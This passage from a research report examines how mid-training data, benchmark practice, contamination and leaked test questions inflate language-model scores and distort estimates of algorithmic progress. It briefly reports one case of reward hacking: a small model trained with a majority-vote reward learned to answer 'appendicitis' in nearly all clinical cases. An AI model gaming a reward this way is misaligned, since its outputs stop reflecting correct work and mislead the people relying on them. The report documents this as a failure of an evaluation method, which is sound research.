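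Loss on text held out from training (validation loss) ranked the mixtures differently. A mixture with Flan had the lowest loss on several text collections, including Wikipedia, but mixtures with Flan did worse on the science questions than those without it. Ordinary web text gave the lowest loss on C4, another collection of web pages. Neither measure can replace the other, because a model may get better at answering questions without getting better at predicting a given kind of text.

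The effect on an unrelated benchmark is clearer in a later Marin run, which took a model that had already finished annealing and trained it further with synthetic mathematics and Flan added to the data. The model's GSM8K score rose from 50.9% to 61.1%, while its MMLU score barely changed, from 65.3% to 65.1%.

Marin ran the final stage of training its 32-billion-parameter model twice from the same starting point, each time with about 1.07 trillion tokens. The second run used almost three times as much mathematics, additional Python code and a better method of shuffling the data. The resulting model scored 14.4 points higher than the first on GSM8K, 13.4 higher on HumanEval and 1.8 higher on MMLU. The average change on twelve other tests, mostly of common sense, language and simple science, was close to zero. The benefit was not confined to mathematics and code, since the score on BBH, a collection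 of difficult and varied reasoning tasks, rose by 4.4 points.

Part of the GSM8K gain came from removing GSM8K test questions that the first version's data had accidentally included. These questions were laid out differently from the standard test, which marks calculations with special tags, and they made the model worse at handling the standard layout instead of raising its score. The team also changed the shuffling and the data at the same time, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. A similar problem affects the 8B trials, since *#934 Phoenix Cooldown Mix Ablation* acknowledges that earlier comparisons had not carefully controlled for the effect of changing the mixture partway through training.

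### Mid-training in seven models

In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) gave seven finished base models a mid-training stage of about 27 billion tokens each. The models had 3 to 24 billion parameters and came from four families. The training data combined general web text and conversations with mathematics, code and worked solutions to scientific problems.

Scores rose by about 15 to 40 points in mathematics and 5 to 12 in code. In a conference abstract covering four of the models, Runwal and colleagues give narrower ranges of 17 to 30 points in mathematics and 6 to 10 in code. They say general performance was preserved, but the results for Granite-3.3, an 8-billion-parameter IBM model, are more mixed.

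| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, average of three tests | 9.0 | 48.8 |
| Code, average of two tests | 2.1 | 10.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (a difficult part of GPQA) | 22.6 | 29.1 |
| GSM8K | 56.3 | 74.2 |
| MMLU | 62.6 | 63.0 |
| ARC | 62.0 | 61.7 |
| HellaSwag | 83.5 | 78.1 |
| WinoGrande | 80.4 | 74.9 |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 52.2 | 47.0 |

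The team's average for general ability, which covers the last six rows, rose slightly from 66.2 to 66.5, but only because it includes GSM8K. The average of the other five tests fell from 68.1 to 64.9. Even with GSM8K included, the general average fell for five of the seven models, by up to 5.5 points. Scores on a second, harder set of general tests rose for five of the seven, though that set also contains mathematics and science. In that set, Granite-3.3 gained nearly 6 points on MMLU-Pro and 1.6 on BBH, so some of the benefit extended beyond the most obvious targets.

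The gains depended heavily on the subject of the data. When the team trained Granite-3.3 on only mathematics and general text, its mathematics average rose by 27 points, but its code average rose by less than one point and its GPQA-Diamond score fell by 5. The code average rose substantially only after the team added code, and the GPQA-Diamond score recovered only after they added science data.

Some of the rise may come from learning how to answer. NVIDIA's Nemotron-H scored 4.2% on GPQA-Diamond before mid-training and 32.0% afterwards. Guessing would be expected to score 25%, so the first score suggests that the model often failed to give an answer the scoring program could read. Mistral-7B went from 1.7% to 70.7% on a set of 500 MATH problems, and a training stage of this size is unlikely to have taught it all of the underlying mathematics.

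Mid-training also damaged Granite-3.3's ability to find information in very long documents, an ability that short benchmarks do not measure. Its score at a length of 128,000 tokens fell from 59.1 to 6.5 because mid-training used much shorter texts. Averaging the model with its earlier version and training briefly on long documents raised the score to 42.2.

The comparison has no control model that continued training on ordinary text for 27 billion tokens, so it cannot show how much of each change came from the new mixture. More training on ordinary text would be unlikely to raise mathematics scores by 15 points or more, but the control would help explain the losses on HellaSwag and WinoGrande.

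### What an equal gain would cost in ordinary pretraining

For a model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, a final stage of 27 billion tokens adds about 0.18% to the training compute. A shorter stage may be enough. Runwal and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter model gained 16 points in mathematics from 31.5 billion tokens, and 14 of those points came from the first 10.5 billion.

No source reports how quickly the same model's score rises with ordinary pretraining, which a direct comparison would need, but the runs of Blakeney and colleagues allow a rough estimate. In those runs, the GSM8K score rose by 4.6 points when the number of tokens doubled, or about 15 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, matching Granite-3.3's 17.9-point gain on GSM8K through ordinary pretraining would require 15 times the original compute, or more than 200 trillion extra tokens for a model pretrained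 on 15 trillion.

This is probably too high, because Blakeney and colleagues' models scored only 10% to 15%, where an S-shaped curve is still fairly flat. If the slope were twice as steep, the same gain would take 3.9 times the compute, or about 44 trillion extra tokens. That is still about 1,600 times as many as the mid-training stage used.

Marin's 8B model allows a comparison that doesn't depend on a slope taken from another study. Marin's *Tootsie 8B dessert v2 ("fiery-hippo")* describes a run of 200 billion tokens with extra mathematics and Flan. After runs of this kind, the model scored 61.1% on GSM8K at a total of about 5 trillion tokens. The main model scored 61.3% at the end of its training, after about 12.7 trillion tokens. The late data therefore gave an apparent multiplier of about 2.5 on GSM8K. It gave no saving in tokens on MMLU, where the model with the shorter training scored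 65.1% and the main model scored 67.6%.

The multiplier is approximate because the main model also received mathematics data in its own last stage and might have reached 61% sooner if the team had ended training earlier. The contrast between the two benchmarks is more reliable because both runs started from the same model.

### Closeness to the target

In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) examined which data helps with which task. They trained models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters on 128 billion tokens, mostly C4 web text. At some point during training, they mixed in code, mathematics, instructions, general questions and answers, or higher-quality web text. They then fine-tuned each model on one of four tasks and measured its error on that task and on C4, the latter to see how much of its ability to predict general text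 it had lost.

The benefits were narrow. For the 1-billion-parameter model, mixing in code lowered the error after fine-tuning on Python from 2.174 to 1.888, while the other four mixtures made no noticeable difference. Mixing in mathematics lowered the error on GSM8K from 0.942 to 0.851. On the SciQ science questions, both code and mathematics slightly increased the error.

Liu and colleagues also measured how closely the words and symbols in each mixture matched those in each task. The more a mixture's match improved on C4's, the more the mixture helped, with a correlation of 0.87 for the smallest models. This agrees with Apple's finding that text similar to benchmark questions raises scores on those benchmarks, although Liu and colleagues measured prediction error, not correct answers.

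Specialisation did not necessarily harm general text prediction. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the model with mathematics in its training data had a lower error on C4 than the model without it (3.018 against 3.134). A model already trained on related material may need to change less during fine-tuning and so forget less. But after fine-tuning on science questions, the code-trained model had a higher C4 error than the control.

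The comparison between mixtures is not entirely fair. The researchers introduced code after about a tenth of training and mathematics after about a third, but the other three only after about two-thirds. Instruction data also made up only 5% of its mixture, while code made up 20% of its own. The weak effect of instruction data may therefore be due to how little of it the models were trained on.

The results on timing seem to conflict with the usual practice of saving special data for the end of training. In the two smaller models, a mixture with 80% code worked best when it began early but did badly when it began late, where 10% was better. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model becomes less adaptable as it trains. Switching entirely to code for the last 45 billion tokens also worked less well than mixing in 20% from early on, even though the switch gave the model about twice as much code.

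Liu and colleagues studied a different choice from Bergsma and colleagues. Bergsma and colleagues varied when a fixed amount of data appeared in training, whereas in the experiments of Liu and colleagues, starting earlier also increased the total amount of code at any given share. Liu and colleagues also tested the models after fine-tuning, when a smooth transition may matter more than how much the model retains from its last batches.

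### Gains in later reinforcement learning

Developers can reply that late-stage data teaches real skills, and that a better starting point for reinforcement learning is valuable in itself. The strongest evidence for this comes from Runwal and colleagues, who applied the same reinforcement learning to models with and without mid-training. The Granite-3.3 model without mid-training finished about 37 points lower in mathematics, 14 in code and 5 in science. Most models without mid-training stayed near zero on AIME problems throughout reinforcement learning.

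Familiarity with a test format is unlikely to explain all of this. The models had to solve problems and write working programs, and reinforcement learning continued to improve them over hundreds of steps. Two of the mid-trained models also scored higher on AIME 2026 as reinforcement learning progressed. That competition took place after all the training had finished, so neither model could have seen its questions.

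Including science data in mid-training raised GPQA-Diamond scores after reinforcement learning by 17 to 28 points, while varying the mix of reinforcement learning problems changed them by less than 2 points. A benchmark score measured just after mid-training can therefore understate how much the mid-training data contributes to the finished model.

However, the reinforcement learning used mathematics, code and science problems, and the six benchmarks in the main comparison test the same three subjects. The results support a real and lasting gain in those subjects but do not establish an equal gain in writing, common sense or work with long documents. Liu and colleagues, whose models were much smaller, list reinforcement learning and larger models among the questions their experiments leave open.

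## Released models compared before and after equal preparation

The experiments described so far measure the effect of targeted data when researchers control the training. They do not show how much such data has contributed to the scores of released models, because most developers say little about what they train on. To estimate that contribution, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave many released models the same extra training on a task and compared their scores before and after. If newer models lead because they had already received such training, their lead should shrink once all the models have had it.

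The models in the study date from March 2021 to June 2024, when targeted data was becoming common. The results therefore don't cover the later mid-training mixtures of Olmo 3 or Nemotron 3.

### Fifty-six models with the same practice

The team tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, from families such as Pythia, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Olmo. It included only models with a known number of training tokens, so that it could estimate their compute as 6ND.

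The team divided the models into older and newer groups at November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention benchmark-related training practices around then. The pretraining mixtures of Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP-Neo included instruction data. The developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of its training text to look more like question answering, and those of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their training mixtures based on benchmark results. In the team's regression of scores on compute, the newer models scored an average of 7.3 points higher on MMLU and 19.1 points higher on GSM8K than older models at equal compute.

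The team then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data. For MMLU, it used the benchmark's auxiliary training set of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions (30 million tokens) from other benchmarks. For GSM8K, it used two public collections totalling about 600,000 mathematics problems (200 million tokens). Each model went through the data three times. Afterwards, the newer models were half a point behind the older ones on MMLU, and the gap on GSM8K was about half a point. Neither difference was statistically significant. The older models had gained far more from the fine-tuning, and some that had started at chance level improved by more than ten points.

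Preparing a model with 7 billion parameters by making three passes through the mathematics data takes about 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP, or 0.03% of the compute used to pretrain Llama 2 7B. An older model could therefore have matched the newer ones on these two tests with almost no extra compute. The newer models' lead still counts as algorithmic progress, but it is weak evidence that they made better use of the rest of their pretraining.

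Equal scores could also arise if fine-tuning damaged the newer models. Several of them, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, at first scored lower after fine-tuning, and the team had to use a smaller learning rate for them. As a check, the team tried five learning rates for each newer model and kept the best, while leaving the older models at their original settings. Even with this advantage, the newer models led by only half a point on MMLU.

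The choice of dividing date made little difference. With a cut-off in either September 2023 or January 2024, the newer models led by 5.6 to 7.4 points on MMLU and 14.6 to 15.8 on GSM8K before fine-tuning, and by at most 1.4 points on either benchmark afterwards. Dividing the models by language gave a similar result. Those trained on both English and Chinese text led those trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, and this lead also disappeared after fine-tuning.

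### Recreating the gap in older models

If practice data explains the gap between newer and older models, fine-tuning only some of the older models on it should produce a similar gap. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning copies of the larger older models for a single pass through the practice data and comparing them with the unmodified originals. The fine-tuned copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead before equal preparation. The team expected this larger difference because every copy was trained on the practice data, whereas some of the newer models may have been trained on little or no such data.

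The researchers then fine-tuned both groups further, and the difference fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark. So the procedure can remove an advantage known to come only from practice.

They also tested whether a simple classifier could tell newer models from older ones by their compute and score. It was right 65% of the time on MMLU and 74% on GSM8K, compared with 50% for guessing. When they replaced the older models with copies fine-tuned on 64,000 practice examples, the classifier was right only 52% to 53% of the time. With so few models, it might have missed a modest difference.

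### Lettered options and cloze format

The clearest evidence about what the newer models had learned comes from changing the question format. Evaluators usually score ARC and HellaSwag in cloze format and MMLU with letters. The team tested all three benchmarks in both formats, with these gaps between newer and older models at equal compute, in points:

| Benchmark | Cloze format | Lettered format | Lettered, after equal preparation |
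|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |

Only the gaps in the lettered column before preparation are statistically significant. On the same ARC questions, newer models have a 12-point advantage when the prompt lists the options with letters and no advantage in cloze format. The newer models were much better at the lettered format, but there is no sign that they knew more science.

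Memorised test questions explain this pattern poorly. A model that had memorised the answers to ARC would probably favour them in cloze format too, unless it had seen the questions only with lettered answer options. Even then, fine-tuning the other models on different questions should not have let them catch up. The gap also appears on GPQA, whose makers restrict access to the questions, and on MuSR, a recent reasoning benchmark. It disappears on both after the same preparation.

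The content of the practice data supports this reading. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, observe that MMLU's training questions mostly test reading comprehension, while its test questions cover general knowledge. Practising on the training questions could teach a model how to answer multiple-choice questions, but little about subjects such as law or chemistry.

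Models also learn to recall a fact and to answer a multiple-choice question about it at different times. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when facts became retrievable in different kinds of task during training. Sentence completion became reliable after 70,000 steps, ordinary multiple choice after 99,000, and questions that ask which option is wrong after 868,000. Early in training, a model can therefore score low on multiple choice despite having knowledge that another format would reveal.

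Models released up to mid-2024 show little average gain in cloze scores over their predecessors, but this does not prove that data had stopped improving knowledge. In Apple's experiments, which also used cloze scores, selecting relevant web pages cut the compute needed for a given MMLU score by a factor of about five compared with unfiltered text, so better data can add knowledge. Cloze scores on MMLU also cover a narrower range than lettered scores, which makes a small real difference harder to detect.

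### The compute frontier

Estimates of algorithmic progress often depend on the models that reach a score with the least compute, so the effect of equal preparation on these models matters more than its average effect. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues drew a frontier through the best scores at each level of compute, once for the models from before November 2023 and once for all 56. The area between the two frontiers is a measure of recent progress. Equal preparation reduced this area sixfold on MMLU, from 0.18 to 0.03, and about fivefold on GSM8K, from 0.42 to 0.08.

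If the frontiers are parallel straight lines on a logarithmic scale of compute, the area between them is proportional to the logarithm of the compute multiplier. If the area fell to a sixth, an apparent saving of, say, 10× would shrink to 10^(1/6), or about 1.5×. This assumes that practice does not change the slope of the lines, which may not be true. Converting the 7-point and 19-point gaps into multipliers would also require knowing how steeply scores rise with compute.

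Practice more directly affects the amount of compute at which scores begin to rise above chance. The team estimated this point for the older models after different amounts of fine-tuning.

| Practice examples | MMLU (FLOP) | GSM8K (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 × 10^22 | 2.2 × 10^22 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10^21 | not given |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 9.1 × 10^21 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10^20 | 4.2 × 10^21 |
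| 320,000 | not given | 1.3 × 10^21 |

On MMLU, training on 64,000 examples lowered the starting point by a factor of about 23, roughly from the compute used to train Pythia 6.9B to that used for Pythia 410M. On GSM8K, training on 320,000 examples lowered it by a factor of 17. The compute needed to reach higher thresholds would fall by the same factor only if this training left the slope unchanged.

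The sharp rise on MMLU remained when the team scored the probabilities that the models gave to the answers, although some researchers have attributed such rises to scoring each answer as right or wrong. Fine-tuning smoothed the curve much more effectively than this change in scoring. A straight line against the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation in MMLU scores before fine-tuning and 95% after fine-tuning on 64,000 examples.

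Preparation can also affect which family of models looks most efficient. Before preparation, Qwen 1.5 was ahead of Llama 2 at every level of compute, and no Pythia model did better than chance. Afterwards, all three families followed nearly the same trend. Across all 56 models, MMLU ranks shifted by an average of 4.8 places and by as many as 16. An analyst who relied on the scores from before preparation would have credited Qwen's developers with a large gain in efficiency.

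### Harder benchmarks where part of the gap remains

The results are less clear on five harder benchmarks. For these, the team reused its fine-tuned models instead of preparing new training data. It used the models fine-tuned on mathematics for MATH and those fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions for the rest.

| Benchmark | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
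| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH, hardest level | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The newer models kept a statistically significant lead on MMLU-Pro and on the hardest MATH problems. These leads may look small because the models' scores span a narrow range. On the MATH problems, the original gap of 1.6 points was about a tenth of the difference between the best and worst models' scores.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the practice did not match these tests closely enough. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while most of the practice questions had four, so the models had little experience of answering "F" or "G". When they randomly removed six wrong options from each question, preparation cut the gap from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant. They also point out that MATH has much more mathematical typesetting than the practice problems.

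The format explanation has some support for MMLU-Pro, but the team did not test it for MATH. The newer models may just be better at difficult mathematics, and an evaluator who keeps adding practice until a gap disappears cannot tell real improvement from familiarity with the format. The results so far fit either a small real improvement or incomplete preparation.

The team repeated its main comparison with 36 instruction-tuned and chat models. After equal preparation, the newer models' lead fell from 6.3 points to 0.1 on MMLU and from 15.4 to 2.7 on GSM8K. Developers' post-training therefore does not fully make up for earlier differences in benchmark practice, perhaps because many early chat models were tuned for pleasant conversation and not for benchmarks.

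### Skills that practice can teach

The main objection to equal preparation is that it may remove real differences along with superficial ones. This objection is serious for GSM8K, because working through 600,000 mathematics problems teaches a model arithmetic and problem-solving as well as how to lay out an answer. If the newer models learned real mathematics from similar data in pretraining, the older models could have learned the same mathematics during fine-tuning. Equal scores afterwards would then show that the skill takes little training to learn, and the newer models' earlier advantage would still have been real.

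The two possibilities affect the measurement of progress differently. A real mathematical skill, even one that takes little training to acquire, may help with physics or engineering, in which case the off-target multiplier is also above one. Familiarity with lettered options helps with little besides multiple-choice tests. The MMLU results are strong evidence of familiarity with the format, while the GSM8K results are inconclusive.

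A gap of zero at equal compute, after equal preparation, might also understate the newer models' progress, because their developers split compute differently between model size and training data. In tests by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, Llama 3 8B performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, with similar pretraining compute. But Llama 3 8B trained on 1,875 tokens per parameter and Llama 2 70B on about 29. Training a small model for that long uses compute inefficiently, so Llama 3 8B should have done worse if nothing else had improved. The researchers call the match noteworthy, and it suggests that better data or methods made up for the inefficiency.

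After fine-tuning, large models still scored well above small ones on MMLU, and compute and training date together explained about 99% of the variation in scores. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) provide broader evidence in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, which covers 24 benchmarks and 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training set, tried three learning rates, and kept the version that did best on a separate set of questions.

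Before fine-tuning, the benchmarks often ranked the models differently, even when they tested the same subject. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and zero for unrelated ones. The average over all pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks ordered a given pair of models the same way about 76% of the time before fine-tuning and 88% afterwards. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, it rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

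A single underlying factor also explained 86% of the variation in scores after fine-tuning, up from 70% before, and this factor rose with pretraining compute. One would expect this if unequal practice had been adding differences specific to each benchmark. But fine-tuning could also strengthen a common factor by removing real specialisation, such as a model's greater skill in mathematics.

To check that fine-tuning had not created the new order, the team measured how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and arXiv dated 2025, after the models' release. For base models, the ranking on this text before fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. Equal preparation therefore reveals an order that already existed. For instruction-tuned models, the agreement was only 0.51, which the team attributes to instruction tuning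 making models worse at predicting ordinary text.

These results show that equal preparation preserves large differences between models, many of which come from scale. They are less informative about two models trained with the same compute, one of which had better data. A direct check would be to train such a pair, confirm on many untargeted tasks that one is better, and see whether it is still better after both are fine-tuned. The test with copies of older models shows that the method removes an advantage from practice, but not that it preserves other advantages.

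The selection of benchmarks may also have made the results look more orderly. Zhang and colleagues needed benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples, and they excluded six for problems such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve after fine-tuning. Most of the remaining 24 are multiple-choice tests, and none involves the long tasks, such as writing software, that matter more for recent models.

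### Assumptions behind the causal claim

Newer models may score higher on average than older ones because they were trained with more compute, had more practice on the test task, or differed in other parts of the training recipe. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used results from before and after fine-tuning to separate the part of this difference due to practice from the rest.

They estimate that practice raised the newer models' scores by 7.1 points on MMLU and 16.8 on GSM8K. After adjusting for compute, everything else contributed −0.4 and 0.0 points, respectively, with standard errors of 0.9 and 3.2. The GSM8K results are therefore also compatible with a real improvement of about 6 points, nearly a third of the original gap. The MMLU estimate is more precise and allows for an improvement of little more than a point.

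The calculation assumes that practice after pretraining has the same effect as similar data during pretraining, and that the fine-tuning was long enough to make earlier practice irrelevant. The data cannot fully confirm either assumption. The classifier test gives some support for the first, since older models with practice looked much like newer ones, but the timing experiments described earlier suggest that when a model sees its data can matter. The second seems plausible for MMLU and GSM8K, where the gaps closed, but doubtful for MMLU-Pro and MATH.

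The causal interpretation is therefore well supported for lettered questions, where the regression, the recreated gap and the change of format all agree. It is less well supported for mathematics, which has no equivalent of the cloze format to remove the benefit of practice while leaving the knowledge intact.

### Reinforcement learning at test time

It is also hard to choose fair practice data for reasoning models. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on 1,000 examples from each of four collections of worked solutions. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 MATH problems, varied by more than 16% depending on the collection. Variation this large can change the result of a comparison between models. The small number of examples may explain part of it, since the 56-model study used several hundred times as many for mathematics.

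Wang and Heckel propose a method that needs almost no outside data. It first trains the model on one problem with a known answer, using reinforcement learning to reward correct solutions in the expected format. It then trains the model on the benchmark's own questions without the answer key. The model writes 32 solutions to each question, and the training program treats the most common final answer as correct and rewards the solutions that reach it. Changing the initial problem changed the MATH500 score by less than 1%.

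The model trains on the test questions but never sees their answers. This could still be contamination if the model merely adapts to those particular questions. To check, the researchers trained several models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. Scores on the two halves were almost the same.

This procedure partly addresses the objection that equal preparation teaches new skills. Apart from one example, the model learns only from its own answers, so a large gain suggests it already had most of the necessary ability but seldom used it in the form the test required.

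The researchers applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other teams had trained further for reasoning. According to published results, those versions led the base model by an average of 27 points. After equal preparation, the lead almost vanished, and the base model overtook several of them. The pattern was similar for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had received extra mathematics data:

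| Model | MATH500 before | MATH500 after | OlympiadBench before | OlympiadBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.6 | 40.5 | 0.1 | 9.6 |
| Version trained for reasoning | 50.0 | 46.3 | 14.7 | 12.5 |

A score of 0.6% hardly measured the starting model's mathematical ability. The comparison is weakened, though, because the scores before preparation come from other papers, which may have used different prompts and settings. Such differences could also explain why the reasoning version appears to get worse. The limit of 3,072 tokens per solution may have held back models trained to reason at length.

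One group of models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, was trained on solutions written by a much stronger model and kept its lead over the Qwen base models after preparation. Wang and Heckel conclude that learning from a strong teacher can bring gains beyond familiarity with the task. The result also shows that their method can leave a large advantage intact.

These comparisons all concern post-training, since a base model and the versions made from it share the same pretraining. For mid-training, the earlier experiment by Runwal and colleagues suggests the opposite, because the Granite model without mid-training remained far behind in mathematics after the same reinforcement learning. That reinforcement learning used known answers, so it differed from the preparation in these comparisons. But the experiment shows that a model without specialised mid-training cannot always catch up through practice,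 so we cannot assume that all late-stage data teaches only the format of a test.

An unfamiliar format can also lower scores on untargeted tasks. Wang and Heckel tested models on a clinical diagnosis benchmark that has no training set. Their preparation raised the accuracy of MedGemma-3-4B, a medical model from Google, from 69.4% to 86%, and that of the smaller Gemma-3-1B from 21.9% to 42.3%. An off-target multiplier measured without preparation may therefore reflect both the models' knowledge and their ability to handle an unfamiliar format.

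The method can also fail badly. Without the one solved example, a small Qwen model learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of the clinical cases, because it was rewarded when its answers matched each other, whether or not the diagnosis was right. Majority voting is also unsuitable for code, because two correct programs may look quite different. This is a considerable gap, since code is one of the main targets of current training mixtures.

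### Cost and incentives

Preparing every model makes evaluation take much more compute. Fine-tuning the 56 models took about 10,000 hours on H100 chips, compared with 400 hours for all the testing. For a small model tested on GSM8K, Wang and Heckel report that supervised fine-tuning and testing together take 32 times as much compute as testing alone, and that their own method takes 6.6 times as much. Zhang and colleagues reply that evaluators could use fewer benchmarks, because rankings from different benchmarks agree better after fine-tuning. LM-Harmony, a public leaderboard, already ranks models after fine-tuning them on the same training sets.

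If evaluators adopted equal preparation widely, it might also reduce the reward for targeting benchmarks. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, model a leaderboard as a game in which each developer can do extra benchmark-specific training. They prove that if, for any developer, the reward for moving up one place outweighs the effort, the game has no stable outcome, because someone always has a reason to train more. If the evaluator does enough preparation, moving up takes so much extra training that no developer has a reason to try.

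One example uses five Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on WinoGrande. Without preparation, 18 extra training steps were enough to change the ranking. After 3,000 steps of equal preparation, the estimate rose to 384,668 extra steps. That estimate extends a fitted curve to more than 100 times the length of the actual training runs, so the exact number is unreliable, though an increase is plausible.

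The proof assumes that the more capable model always scores higher after the same amount of practice, so it does not answer the objection about real differences. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that equal preparation may make it harder to distinguish how well a model generalises from how readily it adapts. A developer who wants to fine-tune a model may care most about how readily it adapts, but someone who uses a model as released needs to know how well it generalises.

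Equal preparation is also hard to apply to the models that set the most important records. Many benchmarks no longer come with training data, and some commercial developers make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues add that an evaluator may be unable to correct for training on proprietary task data, since nobody outside the company can give other models the same preparation.

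## Fresh, altered and private tests as a check on general capability

When it is impractical to prepare all models equally for a test, evaluators can change the test instead. If a benchmark score reflects general capability, the model should do about as well when the questions are new, reworded or in an unfamiliar format.

### What each change removes

| Change to the test | Advantage it removes | Advantage it leaves |
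|---|---|---|
| Same question in new words | Memory of the exact text | Memory of the answer, practice with the format |
| Same problem with new numbers | Memory of the answer | Practice with this type of problem |
| Different answer symbols or order | Habits tied to the usual layout | Knowledge of the subject |
| New questions of the same kind | Memory of particular questions | Practice with the format and subject |
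| A different kind of task | Practice with the format | Skills that both tasks need |

*When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) gives an example of the third change. Replacing the usual answer letters in MMLU with other symbols always lowered accuracy. The questions required the same knowledge as before, so the loss must come from the format.

The gains from most targeted data would persist under the other changes to wording, numbers and questions. A model trained on a million problems in the style of GSM8K should do well on new problems in that style. It can therefore pass a fresh version of the benchmark and still have an on-target multiplier far above its off-target one, a gap that only a different kind of task can reveal.

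### Harder tests

A score can also fall because the new test is harder. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a deliberately harder version of a benchmark that grades whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's code. The new version's reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
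| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 24.3 | 22.7 |

Every model's score fell, so the drops alone are not evidence of overfitting to the old version, but the differences between them are more informative. Most of the lower-scoring models fell further, which could be because the new test separates models more sharply. That does not easily explain why SWE-2 went from third to last of these six. SWE-2's training may have suited the old tasks unusually well, or it may be weak at the kinds of work that Cognition added, such as security patches.

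Drops in points are also hard to compare between strong and weak models. On the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues use, the same increase in difficulty lowers a score of 50% by 23 points, a score of 90% by 13 and a score of 10% by only 6. Evaluators can compare the difficulty of a new version with that of the original by giving both to people, or to older models that cannot have trained on either.

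A drop in score on a fresh test changes an estimate of algorithmic progress only if the drop differs between models. Suppose an older model trained with 10^23 FLOP and a newer one trained with 10^22 FLOP both score 60% on the original test, an apparent saving of 10×. On a fresh version, the older model scores 55% and the newer one 50%. If scores rise by 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, the newer recipe needs 10^(5/12), or about 2.6, times as much compute to match the older model, so the saving shrinks to about 3.8×. If both models had fallen to 50%, the saving would still be 10×.

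### Memorised questions

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured how memorisation alone can affect a score. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on text that included between zero and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Scores stayed close to those of uncontaminated models with up to 10 copies, but jumped to near the maximum with around 100.

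The team then reworded the problems or changed their numbers. Either change reduced scores to 0.04% or less at every model size, even for models that had seen 316 copies. These models were too small to have any real ability in mathematics, so they could only answer from memory.

Schaeffer and colleagues also asked how much extra training on clean text would match the benefit of contamination. They fitted the curve

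L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R)),

where L is the model's loss on the test solutions, C is training compute and R is the number of copies. E(R) is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, while C₀ and α set how quickly the loss falls towards it. E fell from 3.594 with no copies to 0.035 with 316. Almost every model that had seen even one copy had a loss below 3.594, so no amount of training on clean text could match it. The compute multiplier is then infinite, if the fitted curve holds that far. Yet one copy made almost no difference to the share of problems solved, so the same leak can look enormous or negligible depending on the measure.

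Larger models gained more than small ones from the same number of copies. Practice data may instead help small models most. Training on more fresh text diluted the effect of contamination. If a small model is trained on a very large amount of text, an early leak may therefore have little effect, but a leak in the last stage of training has less time to fade.

Fine-tuning on the MATH training set lowered test-set loss for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test set and raised it for models that had seen more, apparently because the latter forgot some of what they had memorised. Giving all models the same fine-tuning before comparing them may therefore remove part of the benefit of contamination, as well as differences in how much they had practised for the test.

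Leaks also occur in released models. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave four base models a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test set. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including any answer options and the reference answer, and none of it was in the prompt.

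| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
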